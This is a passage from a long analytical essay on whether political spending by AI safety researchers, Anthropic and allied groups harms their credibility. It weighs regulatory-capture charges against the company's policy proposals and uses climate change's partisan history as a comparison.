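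Two later sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist took part. Taking part didn't lower the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general, but it didn't increase support for the protesters or their cause either.

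By contrast, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that people judged activist scientists less favorably in both of their experiments. In the first, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both about equally. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist who taught and did research with one whom police had arrested for helping to block a freight train. They rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2 for the other's. They also reported less intention to act on the problem the arrested scientist worked on.

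The apparent contradiction comes mostly from the studies' different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it. Both had already taken a side, so the result can't show whether taking a side reduces trust. Thürmer and colleagues included a scientist who did neither, and participants trusted that scientist more. They reused a description of civil disobedience from an earlier study by Friedman, which had no non-activist scientist for comparison and found no loss of trust. Participants in both studies gave the arrested scientist much the same ratings.

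Even if a survey found that people trust an AI researcher who gives to candidates about as much as one who lobbies, donating might still reduce trust. Testing that requires a comparison with a researcher who has stayed out of politics altogether.

Thürmer and colleagues' design may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because each participant rated both scientists and would easily have noticed the contrast. Even the arrested scientist scored well above the middle of the scale. Participants trusted this scientist less but did not reject what the scientist said.

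### Money

Federal records show that American scientists' political donations have shifted away from Republicans. From 1984 to 2000, about 40% of political donations from college and university employees went to Republicans. By 2021 the share was below 10%, and among professors it was around 5%. Scientists at large energy companies gave Republicans about half of their donations between 2008 and 2012, and about a tenth between 2018 and 2020.

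Republicans' confidence in scientists fell over roughly the same period. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that even after a slight recovery in 2024, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists was 22 percentage points below the share of Democrats. Republican hostility may have caused scientists' partisanship rather than the reverse, since Republican leaders' attacks on climate science and public health gave scientists a reason to stop donating to the party. Research summarized by Harvard Kennedy School, using more than 50 years of data, also found that the gap grew largely because groups with lower trust in scientists moved toward the Republican Party. And few voters look up professors' donations. So although the donation records reveal a lot about scientists' politics, they provide very little evidence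 about whether donating reduces trust in scientists.

Research on scientists' funding is more informative about how people react to a financial interest. Beall and colleagues describe work by Critchley, who found that people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones because they saw them as more benevolent and less interested in personal gain. In a small exploratory study by Fiske and Dupree, the reasons people gave for distrusting climate scientists included lying with statistics, chasing research money and pursuing a liberal agenda. The reasons for trusting them included their wanting to educate the public and save humanity.

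People could distrust a warning about AI for financial or political reasons, and both could apply when the person who issues it works for an AI company and gives to candidates. But the donation may not reduce trust further, because someone who already distrusts a company scientist for the salary may not care about it.

None of these experiments tested the effect of campaign spending. Researchers told participants that an expert had written an op-ed, endorsed a candidate, marched or taken private funding. Any estimate of how much trust an expert loses by donating has to come from these related cases.

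### What people want from scientists

Most people don't think that scientists should keep out of politics, so that view doesn't easily explain the losses of trust. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Some 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter took no position on questions like these.

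Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists getting involved in politics. For the United States, Thürmer and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

The link between right-wing politics and distrust of scientists varies by country, however. In most of the 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found no clear relationship between political orientation and trust in scientists, and in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries right-leaning people trusted scientists more. They suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than their supporters' ideology. Nearly all of the experimental evidence is American, so it may overstate how much trust scientists would lose by taking sides in less polarized countries.

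The survey doesn't show whether people who favor scientists' involvement in policy also favor their involvement in elections. Someone can approve of scientists speaking out in general but resent a scientist who speaks out for the other party.

### Why the losses vary so much

Expressing the main results in standard deviations makes the pattern easier to see, but the comparison is rough because the researchers asked somewhat different questions.

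| What the expert did | Compared with | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a mild law on climate risks | Only describing the risks | +0.20 in credibility | Beall and colleagues |
| Called for compulsory flu shots | Only describing the risks | −0.27 in credibility | Beall and colleagues |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Giving lectures and interviews | −0.15 in competence | Thürmer and colleagues |
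| Helped block a train and got arrested | Teaching and research | −0.54 in credibility of findings | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Endorsed Biden | Announcing a new design | −0.85 among Trump supporters, +0.11 among Biden supporters, in being well informed | Zhang |

Scientists who endorse a candidate lose trust partly because of what the endorsement reveals about them. Zhang uses a scale proposed by Simon Donner, which runs from reporting facts, through recommending policies, to promoting political tactics such as voting a certain way. Scientists reveal more of their worldview as they move along the scale. Trump supporters can learn a scientist's view on emissions from a proposal to limit them, but they learn from an endorsement of Trump's opponent that the scientist wants their side to lose, and they may reasonably wonder what else that preference affects.

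The effect on trust also depends on what people expect. *Nature* surprised many of the people who trusted it. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message raised trust among people who believed that climate scientists generally aim to persuade, and lowered it among people who believed that they aim to inform. Experts known for being neutral therefore have the most trust to lose by taking sides.

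An expert can still speak during an election without dividing the audience. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment in which researchers told some Americans that Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, endorsed the coming COVID vaccine. His endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered intentions by about 9 points on average and split people along party lines. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's canceled out the harm from Trump's. Since both men endorsed the same vaccine, the difference came from how people saw the speaker.

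In two cases, politics damaged reputations for knowledge more than reputations for honesty, which is a little surprising. Trump supporters lowered their ratings of how informed *Nature* was more than their ratings of how unbiased it was, and the arrested scientist in Thürmer and colleagues' study lost more on expertise than on integrity. People seem to infer that a partisan expert has got the facts wrong, which is the knowledge bias that Wood described.

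### From scientists to AI companies and donors

None of these studies used a warning about AI. The closest test would give everyone the same AI warning from the same source and vary only whether the source had stayed out of elections, funded Democrats, funded Republicans or funded both. It would measure belief in the danger as well as trust in the source. A poll on whether AI companies are sincere couldn't replace this experiment, because people may distrust those companies over jobs, privacy or their products without having heard of their political donations.

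The findings apply best to academics and independent researchers, who are the same kind of source as Dave Wilson. People expect them to be fairly neutral, and they have a lot of trust to lose. A computer scientist who publicly endorses a candidate because of AI risk should expect to lose some trust among the opponent's supporters and gain little among the candidate's. A quiet donation would probably reduce trust less, at least until the press reports it.

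AI companies probably lose less trust from each new piece of political spending. People already tend to see privately funded scientists as self-interested, and nobody is very surprised when a company tries to influence politicians. In Zhang's experiment, the Trump supporters who already expected the endorsement lost much less trust when they learned of it. This is a weak defense, because it means the public had already discounted what the company says. It also applies less to a company known for putting safety first, because that reputation can still be damaged.

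Wealthy individuals are between these two cases. A safety researcher who became rich at an AI company might look like an independent expert to one listener and an industry insider to another, and a donation could determine which they see. Trust matters less for campaign groups such as Public First, because people expect them to take sides and few voters depend on them for technical judgments about AI. It matters more whether their activities affect trust in the researchers whose warnings they repeat.

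There is some evidence that when a scientist or journal takes a political side, trust in other scientists falls too. *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the damage to *Nature* itself. The credibility of the arrested scientist's field fell by about 0.25 standard deviations, a little under half as much as that of the scientist's own findings. If AI works similarly, researchers who have never given to a candidate will lose some credibility because of those who have, though less than the donors themselves. Zhang warns that *Nature* may be a special case, because people treat it as representative of science as a whole. Many people may see Anthropic as representative of AI safety in the same way.

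AI spending could reduce trust less than the experiments suggest, because the safety side's largest network supports candidates of both parties, which gives neither party's voters a simple reason to see it as an opponent. But nobody in these studies backed both sides. Voters might see such a donor as balanced, or as merely buying influence wherever it can. A voter may also hear only about the one local race in which the network attacked their candidate.

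Most people also won't notice who takes political sides. Zhang showed participants the endorsement directly. If only one in ten Trump supporters had learned of it, and had reacted as those in the study did, average trust among Trump supporters would have fallen by less than 0.09 standard deviations. An even smaller share of voters may know who funds the AI super PACs. Journalists are more likely to know, and Alabrese and colleagues' results suggest that journalists also react to an expert's politics.

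Finally, a source can lose trust without people changing their minds about the danger. After reading about the endorsement, Trump supporters trusted *Nature* less but were about as likely as before to believe in human-caused climate change. Motta found that attitudes toward research held steady while attitudes toward scientists polarized. This pattern may not hold for AI risk, because most Americans made up their minds about climate change long ago, while people still forming a view of AI risk may depend more on whom they trust. People who lose trust in a source may also stop reading it. The clearest change in behavior in Zhang's experiment was that people passed over an article on a danger they were facing at the time. An AI researcher whose warnings go unread loses influence, even if the people who do read them are as convinced as before.

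## Is the charge of regulatory capture fair?

Critics who call AI warnings a bid for regulatory capture claim that the speaker is self-interested, and specifically that the companies that warn loudest want rules that will hurt their competitors. Anyone can check the second claim against the rules themselves.

### Stigler's industries and Yandle's bootleggers

The best-known version of the capture idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry that stands to gain millions of dollars from an obscure rule will fight for it, while customers who lose a few cents each won't notice. One of the main benefits is control over who can enter the market. If the law requires a license, those who already hold one face fewer competitors.

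Economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 magazine article *Bootleggers and Baptists* added sincere believers to the account of who supports a rule. As Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains, Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made their money from illegal sales. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote the article, and his later *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory "perhaps novel but crude."

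Coal regulation is a good example of such an alliance. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur western coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to keep customers for their high-sulfur coal. The pollution was real, but a simple limit on emissions would have dealt with it, and the choice to require scrubbers instead showed the eastern mines' influence.

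Finding that someone backs a rule for profit doesn't refute the people who back it because they fear the danger. A better test of capture is whether the rule contains a provision that makes sense as a way to raise the backer's profits but not as a way to reduce the stated danger.

### The charge came before the money

Marc Andreessen, whose money later helped start Leading the Future, applied this theory to AI in the summer of 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could, but not to "achieve regulatory capture" or form a government-protected cartel. By capture he meant wealthy companies designing rules that only they could meet (Fortune, 2023). The next month, on a podcast that his firm sponsors, he compared calls for AI regulation to Prohibition, with its Baptists and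 bootleggers (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen's charge had some basis when he made it. Sam Altman had recently recommended licensing AI systems above a certain capability, while saying that he too opposed regulatory capture. Licensing is the kind of entry control that Stigler described, and the head of the leading company was asking for it. OpenAI's leaders may once have hoped to use regulation against smaller rivals, but the company's president has since joined Andreessen in funding the network that wants light rules.

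In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature," according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

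Amodei answered the charge a week later, in a statement mostly about how well Anthropic got on with the Trump administration. He noted that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

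These are good points. A company that wanted to burden startups with paperwork wouldn't ask the state to exempt them. But the law might still help Anthropic compete against the few companies large enough to be covered, or against a startup that is about to grow that large.

Amodei also wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics." Four months later Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group.

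Sacks had made the charge in full before the gifts, so they can't have caused it, but they did make the mechanism more plausible. In Stigler's account, industries get the rules they want by offering politicians things they need, such as votes and campaign money. In 2025 Anthropic mostly had arguments and lobbyists. By the spring of 2026, a member of Congress who read its proposals could also know that a network it helped fund was buying ads in House races.

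By the rule for updating on motive, news of the gifts should have had little effect on people who already agreed with Sacks, because they had less to learn from it. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described Amodei as once again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier AI company. A conservative journalist could have written much the same if Anthropic had given no money.

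### Forty million dollars, with a condition

Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that it didn't want to stay uninvolved, and that vast resources had gone to opposing political groups. It said Public First Action would work for transparency about AI models, no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also addressed the capture charge in advance, writing that good governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less."

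Anthropic gave the second $20 million in July. This time it stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate."

The February announcement hadn't mentioned this condition, and the press treated the gift as election money, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, after a rival super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking him. A reader of those headlines would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was paying for Bores's ads.

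If Public First Action kept to the condition, the money it passed on to Jobs and Democracy didn't come from Anthropic, at least directly. Only about a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June came from Anthropic, so it had plenty of other money to pass on.

A gift reserved for education can still free other money for campaigns. If Public First Action had planned to spend $15 million of its unrestricted funds on education, a $20 million gift would free that $15 million for elections and add $5 million to education spending. If the group had planned to spend nothing on education, the gift would free nothing. The actual amount depends on what the group would have done without Anthropic's money, which only the group's leaders can know.

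The objection also has a basis in tax law. Campaigning can't be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity, and many practitioners take "primary" to mean more than half of its spending. On that reading, a group that spent Anthropic's $40 million on education could also spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections. So the condition keeps the company's own money out of races but may still let the network spend more on them.

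Amodei didn't accept the same limit for himself. In May he gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out when the filings appeared in July. The sum is small compared with $40 million, but it makes it hard for Anthropic to say "our money doesn't go to elections", because few voters will care that the company's money and its chief executive's money are legally separate.

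### Who would pay for the rules?

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes these transparency laws as requiring large developers to publicly describe their safety practices. It is hard to see how a company could use such a requirement to shut out competitors, particularly when it applies only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million.

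Anthropic's own proposal would require much more. The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover developers that meet two conditions. They must build models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single basic calculations) to train, which is about what the largest models of 2023 needed. They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most startups fall far below both thresholds. Unlike the California law as Amodei described it, the framework could cover a new company with no revenue but a very large research budget.

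Covered developers would have to:

- publish a safety framework and certify every year that they follow it;
- publish a risk report every six months, and test results when they release a more capable model;
- hire at least one independent evaluator and give it access to their best models;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days;
- run a security program against theft of their models, and test it.

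Much of the cost of these duties is fixed. Suppose they cost any developer $50 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.7% for one earning $7 billion, the annual rate Anthropic reported in October 2025. A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Anthropic already employs people to write risk reports, so its extra costs would probably be lower still.

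Exempting startups doesn't answer this version of the capture charge, because a mid-sized developer that has just outgrown the exemption still has reason to complain. But I wouldn't give the charge much weight, since a company that can afford to train a model covered by the rules can usually afford to have someone test it.

Anthropic would also have a lot to lose under the framework, which would let a government agency seek fines that grow with a developer's global revenue and, in some cases, ban the developer from releasing further models. A blocked release does the most harm to a company that depends on selling its newest model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei went further in a November 30 essay, warning that big tech shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. The measures he supports include outside evaluators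 with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI.

Waiting periods could hurt or help Anthropic, which is one of the most advanced developers. Rivals would catch up if only the most advanced developers had to wait, but those developers would keep their lead if everyone had to.

The best evidence for capture comes from a part of Anthropic's program that has less to do with catastrophe. The company wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Both measures would hold back Chinese developers that sell similar products for less. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its cheap and capable Kimi K3, Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks, who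 had left the White House by then, suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its business. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and conceded that one "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition."

National security officials who own no shares in Anthropic also favor chip controls, and Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Still, a listener who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its commercial interests should doubt its views on distillation well before its views on biological weapons.

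### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, less than three weeks before the midterms, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework," but the draft and the framework differ quite a lot.

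| Subject | Framework, June | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Government sets standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Government or pooled funding, to keep them independent | The developer may, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Several options, one of which is to go through the courts | Only a federal court can do it, at the Commerce Department's request |
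| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The danger also has to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

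Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft much weaker. FRONTIER sets requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected that without them, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also directs the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it doesn't direct the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

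Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Overriding state laws is a problem for FRONTIER too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged FRONTIER's forerunner the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

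Hashim concluded that the draft reads like business interests winning out over safety. He also credited Anthropic with stronger provisions on security and automated AI research. He thought the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had targeted it, which is a more sympathetic motive than profit but still a self-interested one.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the text with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would like in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an opening offer anchors the negotiation. In December Amodei admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a seemingly complete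 bill. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese translation of his post, *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic will support federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states.

The draft also fits poorly with Sacks's theory that Anthropic was frightening people into accepting heavy regulation. In private, the company asked for lighter regulation than two members of Congress had already proposed. A firm trying to drive out its rivals with compliance costs wouldn't do that. But a firm that expects regulation and wants to write it might, which would fit Stigler's theory of regulation.

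Critics can't count both strong and weak proposals as proof of capture without saying what would count against it. The scrubber test helps. The danger that Anthropic describes doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why a state court should lose the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's interest in avoiding interference explains both. On those clauses the charge is fair, and the people who pressed it hardest were safety advocates. Hashim's examples of critics include Bores, whom Public First's Democratic arm had paid to support. (He had already lost his primary, so he had little to fear from offending anyone.)

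### The same test for the other side

Brad Carson of Public First in turn accuses the industry-side donors of regulatory capture. The charge fits the plain meaning of the term, since the firms that a rule would restrain are paying to weaken it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. It differs from the kind in which incumbents use licensing to keep out competitors, because these donors mostly want less regulation.

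Leading the Future's allies often argue that preemption, its main demand, would help startups, but SB 53 already exempts companies that small. If Congress overrode that law, the change would mainly benefit large developers such as Greg Brockman's OpenAI. The argument is stronger for other state AI laws, such as those on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to quite small firms. A donor could sincerely want to spare those firms from fifty sets of rules.

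OpenAI published its own federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified the preemption of state rules far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that its safeguards depend on. If Congress acted on the detailed parts first, companies would be free of state rules before the federal ones worked. Critics found much the same fault in Anthropic's draft.

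The two sides differ most in what their donors would give up. Anthropic has asked for some rules that would bind it and could cost it a lot. It also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Leading the Future's donors would give up very little if they got their way. So anyone who rejects Anthropic's warnings because of its financial interests has at least as much reason to reject Andreessen's reassurances.

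### Company money and other money

Among donors on the safety side, Anthropic is the most self-interested, and its $40 million carries the tightest restrictions. After the July gift, that money made up at most about 40% of what Public First Action had raised. Other donors, many of them undisclosed, gave the rest.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff went to super PACs with no such restrictions. Employees who own shares in the company gain if a rule protects its business and lose if a regulator blocks its next model, so their interests largely match their employer's. But they decide separately, and one person's gift has little effect on the value of their shares. An employee who owns $10 million in shares and gives $400,000 would break even only if the gift raised the company's value by 4%. No single donation is likely to do that, so conviction is a better explanation than profit.

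The charge of seeking profit fails against donors who have no stake in an AI company. An academic who gives $1,000 because of the risk of extinction won't make money if Congress requires audits. Such donors can still be what Yandle called Baptists, sincere people who support a law without noticing a clause that someone else wanted in it. Their best protection is to read the bill. In October, the safety advocates who read Anthropic's draft objected within days.

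## Did political alliances and money make climate change a partisan issue?

Critics who fear that campaign money will split opinion on AI along party lines point to climate change. Americans in both parties once cared about the environment about equally, and now few issues divide them more. The history partly supports this fear, since many voters seem to have taken sides because politicians did, and environmentalists' closeness to Democrats may have contributed. But little evidence suggests that campaign spending started the split, and the best study of oil money suggests that it mostly went to politicians who had already chosen a side.

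### From agreement to a fifty-point gap

In 1970 the Senate amended the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and only one member of the House declined to support it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts that Congress expanded the law in 1990, by 401 votes to 25 in the House and with 89 votes in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, a Republican from Kentucky, voted for the expansion in the Senate, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored it in the House. By 2014 McConnell was arguing that Congress had a duty to rein in the Environmental Protection Agency. A few months later Inhofe, by then a senator, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

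Polls show voters dividing over roughly the same decades.

| When | Question | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-to-late 1970s | Does the country spend too little on the environment? (General Social Survey) | About 10 points |
| 1990 | The same | Close to zero, with more than 70% of both parties saying yes |
| 1997 | Will global warming seriously threaten you or your way of life? (Gallup) | 15 points |
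| 2015 | Will global warming happen in your lifetime? (Gallup) | 52 points (89% to 37%) |
| 2021 | Will global warming seriously threaten you or your way of life? (Gallup) | More than 50 points |

Some of this growth comes from pollsters first asking about the environment in general and later about global warming, which divides the parties about twice as much. Some of it could also come from people changing parties. Conservative Southern Democrats and liberal Northeastern Republicans were common in the 1970s, and the parties would have moved apart as those voters left, even if nobody had changed their mind about pollution.

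But switching parties can't be the whole explanation. On the General Social Survey's spending question, Republican support fell sharply over the two decades after 1990 while Democratic support stayed about the same, so total support fell. People who only change parties don't alter the national total, so some Republicans must have changed their minds. (They may have soured on government spending in general, which also lost support in the early 1990s.)

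Politicians had started to divide much earlier. Guber cites a 1976 study of the House that found Democrats voting for environmental protection more often than Republicans, even after adjusting for differences between their districts. The usual measure of the divide is the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. By 2013 the average Democrat scored more than 70 points higher than the average Republican. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, uses the same scorecards to trace how members of Congress split into strongly green and strongly anti-green camps. The League chooses which votes to count, so the scores may exaggerate the gap if it picks the most contentious ones, but nobody seriously doubts that the gap is large.

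### Heninger's account

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, published a report on this history in 2024, partly as a lesson for people who worry about AI. He argues that the environment became a partisan issue because of the allies that particular people chose, and that it could have stayed bipartisan if they had chosen differently.

AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* begins with Al Gore, who had studied under one of the first scientists to work on global warming. As a Democratic congressman in the 1980s, Gore led hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups took up climate change as a main cause after the hot, dry summer of 1988. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed them.

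In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger says environmentalists' mistake was failing to look for a rising Republican to work with as well as Gore. He doesn't blame them for working with Gore. He thinks Republicans were still receptive. Reagan had praised the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously, and the first President Bush's administration supported the UN climate convention of 1992.

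Two defeats then made the alliance with Democrats a liability. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon. The administration granted exemptions to industries that complained, which encouraged others to complain, and it eventually settled for a small gasoline tax. Backing the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Heninger acknowledges that gun control and Newt Gingrich's national campaign also hurt the Democrats that year.

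The other defeat was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Before the negotiations, the Senate unanimously declared that it would not support a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to save the talks, but the resulting treaty limited emissions only from rich countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. His administration had run a media campaign for the treaty, and researchers surveyed the public before and after. Overall opinion hadn't changed, but strong Democrats had come to support the administration's policy more and strong Republicans had come to oppose it.

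In 1989, fossil fuel companies and some manufacturers formed their own alliance, the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and hired skeptical experts, but most of them had no public position on climate change until 1996 or 1997, well after Republicans had taken Congress. Heninger isn't sure whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them.

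Partisan division hurt environmentalists in ways that matter to anyone campaigning for AI laws. Congress passed major environmental laws less often once the issue became partisan, and presidents kept reversing each other. Clinton signed Kyoto and George W. Bush abandoned it; Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it and Joe Biden rejoined. The conflict also failed to win over the public. Guber notes that 37% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2016, about the same as when Gallup first asked in 1989.

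### Or was a clash unavoidable?

Heninger's chronology is more convincing than his explanation. A critic who reviewed the report as if for an academic conference found the causal claim poorly supported. Much of the evidence concerns Gore and Clinton, whom environmental groups didn't control. Heninger says little about what the groups did to drive Republicans away, or which Republicans would have worked with them if asked. Gore was also holding hearings in the 1980s, while Republican concern for the environment was rising, so his involvement alone can't have divided the parties.

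The critic suggested that the conflict may have been unavoidable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies wanted incompatible things and each was strong enough to win over a major party. The conflict began in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits. On this view, a Republican counterpart to Al Gore would have lost the argument within the party, and the choice may have been between partisan action on climate and no action.

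Other countries provide a partial test. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they live to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as anywhere else, and seven countries had no significant gap. Heninger emphasizes France and South Korea, where politics is very partisan but climate change is not a partisan issue. But neither country produces much oil, gas or coal, so both also fit the theory that a clash with fossil fuel producers made the American divide inevitable. Australia also fits this theory, because it exports a lot of coal and, according to Guber, has one of the deepest party divides.

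Britain fits the theory less well. It produces oil and gas, yet its parties largely agreed on climate policy between 2006 and 2010, and Pew found no significant gap there in 2021. The American vote of 1990 is also a problem for the theory, because most Republicans voted for the new Clean Air Act rules even though they imposed real costs on coal-burning power companies. But a law that makes a company clean up its smoke is much less threatening than one that aims to shrink its market, so the companies may not yet have seen their survival as at stake.

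A conflict between environmentalists and oil companies was probably unavoidable. How closely it would follow party lines was less certain, and the choice of allies could have affected that.

### How party cues work

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that shows party supporters which side of an issue is theirs. Most voters rely on people they trust for technical questions, and Guber explains that party is one of the most common ways to decide whom to trust. Republican voters get a cue from their own side when they hear Republican senators call global warming a hoax. When they hear Gore warn about it, the cue comes from the other side, and they may conclude that the whole subject is a Democratic issue.

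If cues matter, people who follow politics closely should be the most divided, because they hear the most cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested this by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which evidently come from somewhere else, most likely religion.

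Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who paid attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was the only country where an interest in politics went with both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. An experiment in a national survey suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a similar shift in Congress on evolution would make no difference.

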